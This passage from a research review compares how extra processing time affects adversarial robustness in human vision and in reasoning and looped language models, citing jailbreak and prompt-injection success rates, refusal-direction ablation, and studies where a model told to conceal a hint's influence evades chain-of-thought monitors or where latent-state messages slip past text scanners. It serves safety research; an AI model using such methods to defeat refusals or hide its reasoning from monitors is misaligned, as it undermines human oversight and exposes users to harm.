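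Longer viewing could help separate these cases. If people first report a snake and then see the spider again, the perturbation caused an error that they corrected with more time. If they keep reporting a snake, either the picture now contains one or extra time does not help. The experimenters would then need an independent way to decide what the picture shows.

### Attackers that learn from a model's answers

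Adaptive attacks on language models succeed far more often than fixed ones. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, reported that nearly all confirmed jailbreaks of the frontier models it tested came from an attacking model that rewrote its prompt after refusals, usually succeeding within one or two rewrites. Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play, worked in at most 0.2% of about 50,000 attempts against each model. Wu and colleagues measured the benefit of longer reasoning on fixed collections of prompts, so their results may not hold against an attacker who revises prompts.

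Fixed attacks can also favour newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on prompts that attacking models generated to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-6 Astra refused most of them, while its predecessors did worse, as OpenAI expected. Some of the difference may be real robustness, but the prompts were not designed to defeat Astra, just as the spider perturbation was not designed to fool a human brain.

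OpenAI therefore also used attackers that respond to the model's answers over several turns. A model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the n attempts the attacker is allowed. Astra again did better than earlier models, although OpenAI had not trained it against these attackers. OpenAI attributes the improvement to better robustness training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

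*SecInfer* (2025) is more relevant to extra time because its defence consists of additional inference-time compute. The system samples several chain-of-thought responses and combines them in a way that favours the user's task. Its designers built six adaptive attacks, aimed at the reasoning, the sampling or the combining. The attacks made correct answers less common but failed to make the system carry out the planted instructions. The system stayed more useful when the attacker didn't know its prompts. Outside attackers might also find weaknesses that the designers missed.

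A stricter method is to train a new attacker for every target. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to do this for reasoning models with and without added defences. Each attacker received about 19,200 responses from its target. Equal budgets make the comparison fairer, but the researchers chose this budget by observing when attackers stopped improving against undefended models. A defended model might take longer to break, and stopping the search too early would then overstate the value of the defence. The same problem would arise if researchers chose a budget by attacking a model with short reasoning and then used it to test long reasoning.

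### How often injections succeed against recent models

Developers now publish success rates for automated attackers. OpenAI uses GPT-Red, an attacking model trained through self-play, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes the results that OpenAI reported in October for another model, GPT-6 Sol. VentureBeat gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by number of attempts, and Digital Applied (2026) gives coding results for two later Anthropic models.

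| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect injection | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect injection | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, indirect injection | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, graphical interface, with reasoning | 17.8% for one attempt; 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, restricted coding environment | 0% in 200 attempts |
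| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, coding, adaptive attacker | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, coding, adaptive attacker | 0.41% |

The two companies' tests differ, so their figures are not comparable. TechRepublic also cautions that OpenAI's rates were measured in test environments and do not give the chance of a breach in ordinary use.

A low success rate per attempt gives limited reassurance if the attacker can keep trying. If every attempt against GPT-6 Astra had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed about 19% of the time. Attempts are not independent in practice, however. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, but independent attempts would have passed 78.6% after only eight. Some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others, and the attacker never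 succeeded on about a fifth of them. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the success rate within 200 attempts to 57.1%.

Newer models are not always more robust. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, scored between Opus 4.8 and an earlier model, Mythos Preview, on coding and computer-use tests. It also had the best result so far on an outside injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes the same model and its safeguards as less effective at blocking injections. These accounts are compatible because Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in coding, so a score between the two older models would put it behind Mythos Preview.

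Whether reasoning appears to help can also depend on the attacker. In the coding tests of Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 described earlier, switching to a stronger attacker reversed the effect of reasoning on both models.

### A test that would be fair to both

The fairest comparison would give people and reasoning models the same pictures and the same question, such as which of eight objects a photograph shows. People would see each picture for about 60, 250 or 1,000 milliseconds before a mask, or with no time limit. The models would answer at four lengths of reasoning. For each system, the attacker would start a new search at each of the four processing times, then test every attack at all four to produce a table of S(u, t).

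An attacker can't get the gradients of a brain, so the experimenters would have to withhold the models' gradients too. The attacker would see only the chosen answers and could use them to refit a substitute network. A search on people would pool answers from many viewers, so it would find perturbations that work on an average person. To match this, the attacker should search against several different reasoning models together. The experimenters should compute the final score on people and models not used in the search.

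It is realistic to collect 19,200 answers from people, the number used in the study that trained attackers against reasoning models. Each participant in Veerabadran and colleagues' Experiments 2 to 4 made 96 choices, not counting attention checks, so an experiment with 389 participants collected about 37,000. Two experiments of that size could provide roughly enough answers for a search at each of the four viewing times. The experimenters should also plot success against the number of answers used, because an attack that is still improving when the budget runs out has not reached the system's limit.

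Researchers would need to know what each picture shows without relying on people who had a long look, since that would make the answers of those who looked longest correct by definition. They could render the objects from three-dimensional models and keep the perturbations small. Clean pictures and pictures with flipped perturbations would serve as controls, so that a general improvement with viewing time would not be mistaken for protection.

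If S(t, t) falls towards the controls as t grows in both systems, extra time protects both against an attacker who adapts. If an attack fails only at processing times other than the one it was built for, extra time mainly makes old attacks out of date. The experimenters could then repeat the searches on the models with full access to their weights. A large jump in success would show how much a search that uses only the models' answers can miss, which would be a reason to treat the human results as a lower bound on how easily people can be fooled.

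## Language models that reason without writing out their steps

Models that use latent reasoning repeat their internal computation, as the visual cortex does, without writing out steps. If longer latent reasoning makes these models harder to attack, the protection does not depend on a written chain of thought. If it doesn't, the robustness gains in models like o1 probably come from the written steps or from the training that produces them.

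### Feeding the last hidden state back in

An ordinary language model draws each token using the vector at its top layer, called the last hidden state, and then looks up that token's embedding as its next input. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a method called Coconut that skips the drawing and the looking up. After a prompt x₁, …, xᵢ, the model's inputs are

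e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, …

where e(x) is a token's embedding and each h is the last hidden state from the position before. After a number of these latent steps, the model goes back to text and writes its answer. Because it never rounds a step to a word, a slight disturbance can pass from one step to the next.

Training starts from solutions written in words. At each stage, the developers replace one written step with a fixed number of latent steps. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a later method called CODI trains a model with latent steps to match the hidden states of a teacher model that reasons in words.

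### Running the same layers several times

The other design repeats layers before each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model of this kind, called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. Its first layers encode the prompt as e. A middle block then updates a state s, which starts as random noise:

s(k+1) = f(s(k), e).

The last layers turn the final state into a prediction of the next token. Training used a random number of repetitions, averaging 32, so the operator can choose how many to run.

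The Ouro models, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, run their whole stack of layers four times per token. The prompt enters once, as the starting state, and each later loop computes h(k+1) = f(h(k)). After loop t, an exit gate gives a probability λₜ of stopping, and the model stops at the first loop n where

1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ)

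reaches a threshold that the operator sets.

Huginn receives its input again at each recurrent step, like a viewer who can keep looking at a picture, while Ouro receives it only once and then works from its hidden state. Both still write their answers token by token, and the "Thinking" versions of Ouro also write a chain of thought.

Several successors try to make extra loops more reliable. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) reports that running a small looped model for twice as many loops as it was trained on raised its prediction loss by 0.454 with an ordinary design and by 0.060 with the paper's new design. *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026) proves limits on how much a disturbance in the starting state can grow from loop to loop.

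### What the systems have in common

| | Visual cortex | Written chain | Fed-back hidden state (Coconut) | Looped layers (Huginn, Ouro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State visible to outsiders | Only through brain recordings | Yes, unless the provider hides it | Only with access to activations | Only with access to activations |
| State in the same medium as the input | No | Yes, both are tokens | Partly: it enters where words do but matches no word | No in Huginn; partly in Ouro, where it re-enters at the first layer |
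| Fixed-size state | Yes | No, it grows with each token | No, it grows with each latent step | Yes, while the model works on one token |
| Outcome-based reinforcement learning | Learning rule unknown | Usually | No, it learns from written solutions | No, it learns to predict text; Ouro-Thinking also learns from reasoning examples |

As the last row shows, the o1 models learned to use their reasoning steps well through reinforcement learning, and these latent models did not have that training. A weaker result for latent reasoning could therefore be due to the training rather than the missing text.

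The three views lead to different predictions. If extra computation time itself protects a model, attacks should succeed less often with each added latent step. If written reasoning is more exposed to attack, latent reasoning should be more robust against attackers who can only send text, because they can't read the latent steps or write imitations of them. White-box attackers can read the activations, so latent reasoning should have no such advantage against them. If robustness is limited by how well the model represents the input, extra steps should help only when the first pass already represents the attacked input well.

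### More loops and harmful requests

In the original Ouro evaluation, Zhu and colleagues gave the models 330 harmful requests at each setting from one to eight loops, and a language model scored the answers. Harmfulness fell as loops increased, even beyond the four used in training. At four loops, the Thinking models gave the most harmful kind of answer to less than 1% of requests. But the requests were undisguised, so the test measured ordinary refusal rather than resistance to an attacker.

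Two studies from October 2026 went further. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, used 260 plain harmful requests and discarded garbled answers before scoring. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, also used jailbreaks from three automated attacks: one that uses gradients to find a suffix, one that evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR, which rewrites prompts.

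| Harmful requests that the model helped with | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, plain (Azizi and colleagues) | 62.2% | 20.5% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, plain (Azizi and colleagues) | 34.4% | 5.4% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| Ouro-1.4B, plain (Wang and colleagues) | 25.9% | 39.3% | 26.9% | 24.4% |
| Ouro-1.4B, jailbreaks (Wang and colleagues) | 29.9% | 48.9% | 61.8% | 61.1% |
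| Ouro-2.6B, plain (Wang and colleagues) | 41.1% | 21.7% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| Ouro-2.6B, jailbreaks (Wang and colleagues) | 48.1% | 70.2% | 72.9% | 71.5% |

More loops generally helped against plain requests, though unevenly in Wang and colleagues' data, but they made jailbreaks more successful. Some of the increase in jailbreak success after the first loop may come from greater competence, because a model that writes broken text cannot give much harmful help. Azizi and colleagues had to discard about 40% of Ouro-1.4B's answers at one loop. Greater competence can't explain why the success rate did not fall between two loops and four, when most answers were coherent.

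Azizi and colleagues' jailbreak test fits this pattern better than it first appears. They asked Ouro-2.6B-Thinking to answer as a character without morals. Going from one loop to four reduced harmful help from 44.7% to 8.0% without the role-play, but only from 83.0% to 71.7% with it, so the attack removed most of the extra loops' benefit.

Wang and colleagues also come close to testing an adaptive attacker. They built attacks against each of four loop counts and tried every attack at all four. The gradient-based attack succeeded against Ouro-1.4B 74.1% of the time at the loop count it was built for and 54.6% at the others. PAIR's success rates against Ouro-2.6B were 85.7% and 64.1%, while the genetic attack on that model worked equally well whether or not the loop count matched. Changing the number of loops therefore makes some old attacks less effective, but an attacker who searches again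 at the new count recovers the loss.

### What the later loops add

Zhu and colleagues suggested that safety improved because more loops help a model tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. In a two-dimensional projection of the models' internal states, the two kinds of prompt moved further apart as the number of loops increased.

Azizi and colleagues trained a probe on the whole state instead and found that the information was there almost from the start. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the probe scored 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The direction in the state associated with refusing took longer to form. When they removed this direction from Ouro-1.4B at four loops, refusals of harmful requests fell from 95% to 13%. In Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the same removal reduced refusals only from 95% to 89%, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

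For plain requests, the representation view predicts this, because the later loops act on evidence that the first loop had already extracted. It also shows that good evidence isn't enough to make a model refuse, since the one-loop model could distinguish harmful requests and still help with them.

Training can move the refusal earlier. Azizi and colleagues trained Ouro-1.4B on the same refusal examples in two ways, correcting the output of either the last loop or a randomly chosen loop. When run for only one loop, both versions helped with about 1% of harmful requests, down from 27%. But at that depth, the version trained on the last loop also refused 87% of harmless requests, and the version trained on random loops refused 59%. Both rates are too high, but the gap suggests that a model's behaviour at a given depth depends heavily on whether training ever corrected its output at that depth.

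Wang and colleagues also used a method called SafeBridge to train across several depths, which reduced the average jailbreak success rate on Ouro-1.4B from 50.4% to 4.6%. But they reused their existing attacks on the retrained model, so an attacker who searched for new ones might succeed more often.

### Noise in the state

In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the starting state of eight looped models. When the noise was twice the size of the state, Ouro-1.4B refused 25% of safety-related requests, down from 73% without noise. Most of the 73 changed answers were not harmful. Only 12 carried out the request, while others misread it or never reached an answer. When the noise was four times the size of the state, the Ouro models' answers no longer related to the prompt. Huginn and two similar models were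 unaffected even at fifty times the size.

Huginn learned to reach its answer from random starting states and receives a clean copy of the prompt at every pass, so noise in its state fades, as it would in a contraction mapping. An attacker's text is part of the prompt and would re-enter at every pass too, so Huginn's stability under noise is no reason to expect it to resist jailbreaks or prompt injections.

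The same study gives a reason extra loops might change so little. In six of the eight models, the predictions for 76% to 89% of answer tokens were already final after the first loop. Later loops mostly increased the model's confidence in those predictions.

### Latent steps against written ones

*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison of latent and written reasoning under attack. The researchers put five tokens in front of school mathematics problems, leaving the problems themselves unchanged. They used gradients to choose tokens that would push the model towards a particular wrong answer.

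| Accuracy on school mathematics | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, written steps | 40.7% | 25.3% |
| CODI, built on the same model, latent steps | 56.0% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, written steps | 77.3% | 61.4% |
| CoLaR, built on the same model, latent steps | 27.3% | 0.2% |

Latent reasoning did far worse than written reasoning, but the attack method may explain some of the gap. Gradients pass smoothly through latent steps but not through the random choice of a word, so the attacker may have come closer to the worst-case attack on the latent models. Chen and colleagues also ran a test without gradients, in which they added irrelevant sentences containing numbers. The latent models again lost more accuracy, so the attack method can't explain the whole gap. Latent methods also typically use only about ten steps, so the amount of computation differed too.

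The researchers then swapped the latent reasoning steps between clean and attacked versions of the problems. When CODI received its steps from the clean versions, its accuracy on the attacked problems rose from 2.7% to 25.7%. The attack therefore lowered accuracy partly by corrupting the steps, but the prefix also did damage that clean steps could not repair.

In models that reason about pictures, the latent steps hardly affected the answers. Replacing all the latent steps of one such model, LVR, with zeros left its accuracy on a set of visual questions with clean pictures at 72.0%. Perturbing the pictures with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 cut its accuracy to 0.3%. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports a similar result for Coconut, where attempts to steer the output by disturbing the latent steps usually succeeded less than 10% of the time. Adding more latent steps cannot correct a model's answer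 if those steps do not affect it.

### The missing experiment

Added loops did not reduce the success of optimised jailbreaks in these experiments, which is evidence against the simplest version of the view that more computation time protects a model. The experiments provide less evidence about whether a visible chain of thought makes a model easier to attack, because Chen and colleagues' attackers did not try to read or imitate a chain, and nobody seems to have measured resistance to prompt injection at different numbers of latent steps.

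A fair test would train three versions of one pretrained model on the same problems, with the same reward for correct final answers. The first would write out its steps, and the second would take latent steps. The third would write meaningless filler tokens, which would give it the time and visible tokens of a written chain without the content. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that some models can use such tokens for extra computation.

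The versions should also use the same amount of computation. A model that runs L layers T times at each of M positions makes LTM layer passes, so four loops over 500 tokens take roughly as much computation as one loop over 2,000. The experimenters would then plant instructions in arithmetic problems, where the rule is clear, and test each version at several amounts of computation. An attacker who sees only the answers would start a new search for each test, with the same number of attempts. The experimenters should compare white-box results separately because the gradients differ. They should also swap the steps between problems, as Chen and colleagues did, to confirm that the model uses them.

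If attack success fell at the same rate in all three versions, time would be the likely cause. If only the written version improved, the content of the steps would matter, and o1's protection would have little to do with how recurrence protects vision models.

### What defenders lose

Latent reasoning hides the steps from both attackers and defenders, whereas a company that conceals a written chain can still read it. Defenders would have to read the model's activations instead. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites a case where a probe on a Coconut-style model with deliberately planted misbehaviour detected bad reasoning behind answers that looked fine. But a probe detects only what its designers trained it to detect, and *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns that unreliable tools could lead people to monitor the wrong features.

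Latent computation can also make the reasoning a model still writes out less informative. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, gave Ouro-1.4B-Thinking a hint that contained the answer and told it to conceal what had influenced it. They then scored how reliably a monitor could tell from the chain of thought that the model had used the hint. On logic problems, the score fell from 77.9% at four loops to 41.8% at eight. It also fell on science and engineering questions but changed little on five other tasks. Looped models were not consistently harder to monitor than ordinary ones. The question may already matter beyond small models, as the study notes speculation that GPT-6 Astra has a looped design. OpenAI found that model's chain of thought harder to monitor than those of its predecessors.

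Models can also pass latent states to one another instead of text, so a scanner that checks messages for planted instructions would have no words to check. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (2026) reports that passing latent states raised compliance with harmful requests in 13 of 24 settings, by up to 24.6 percentage points, with no attacker involved. In some other settings, it made the receiving model safer.
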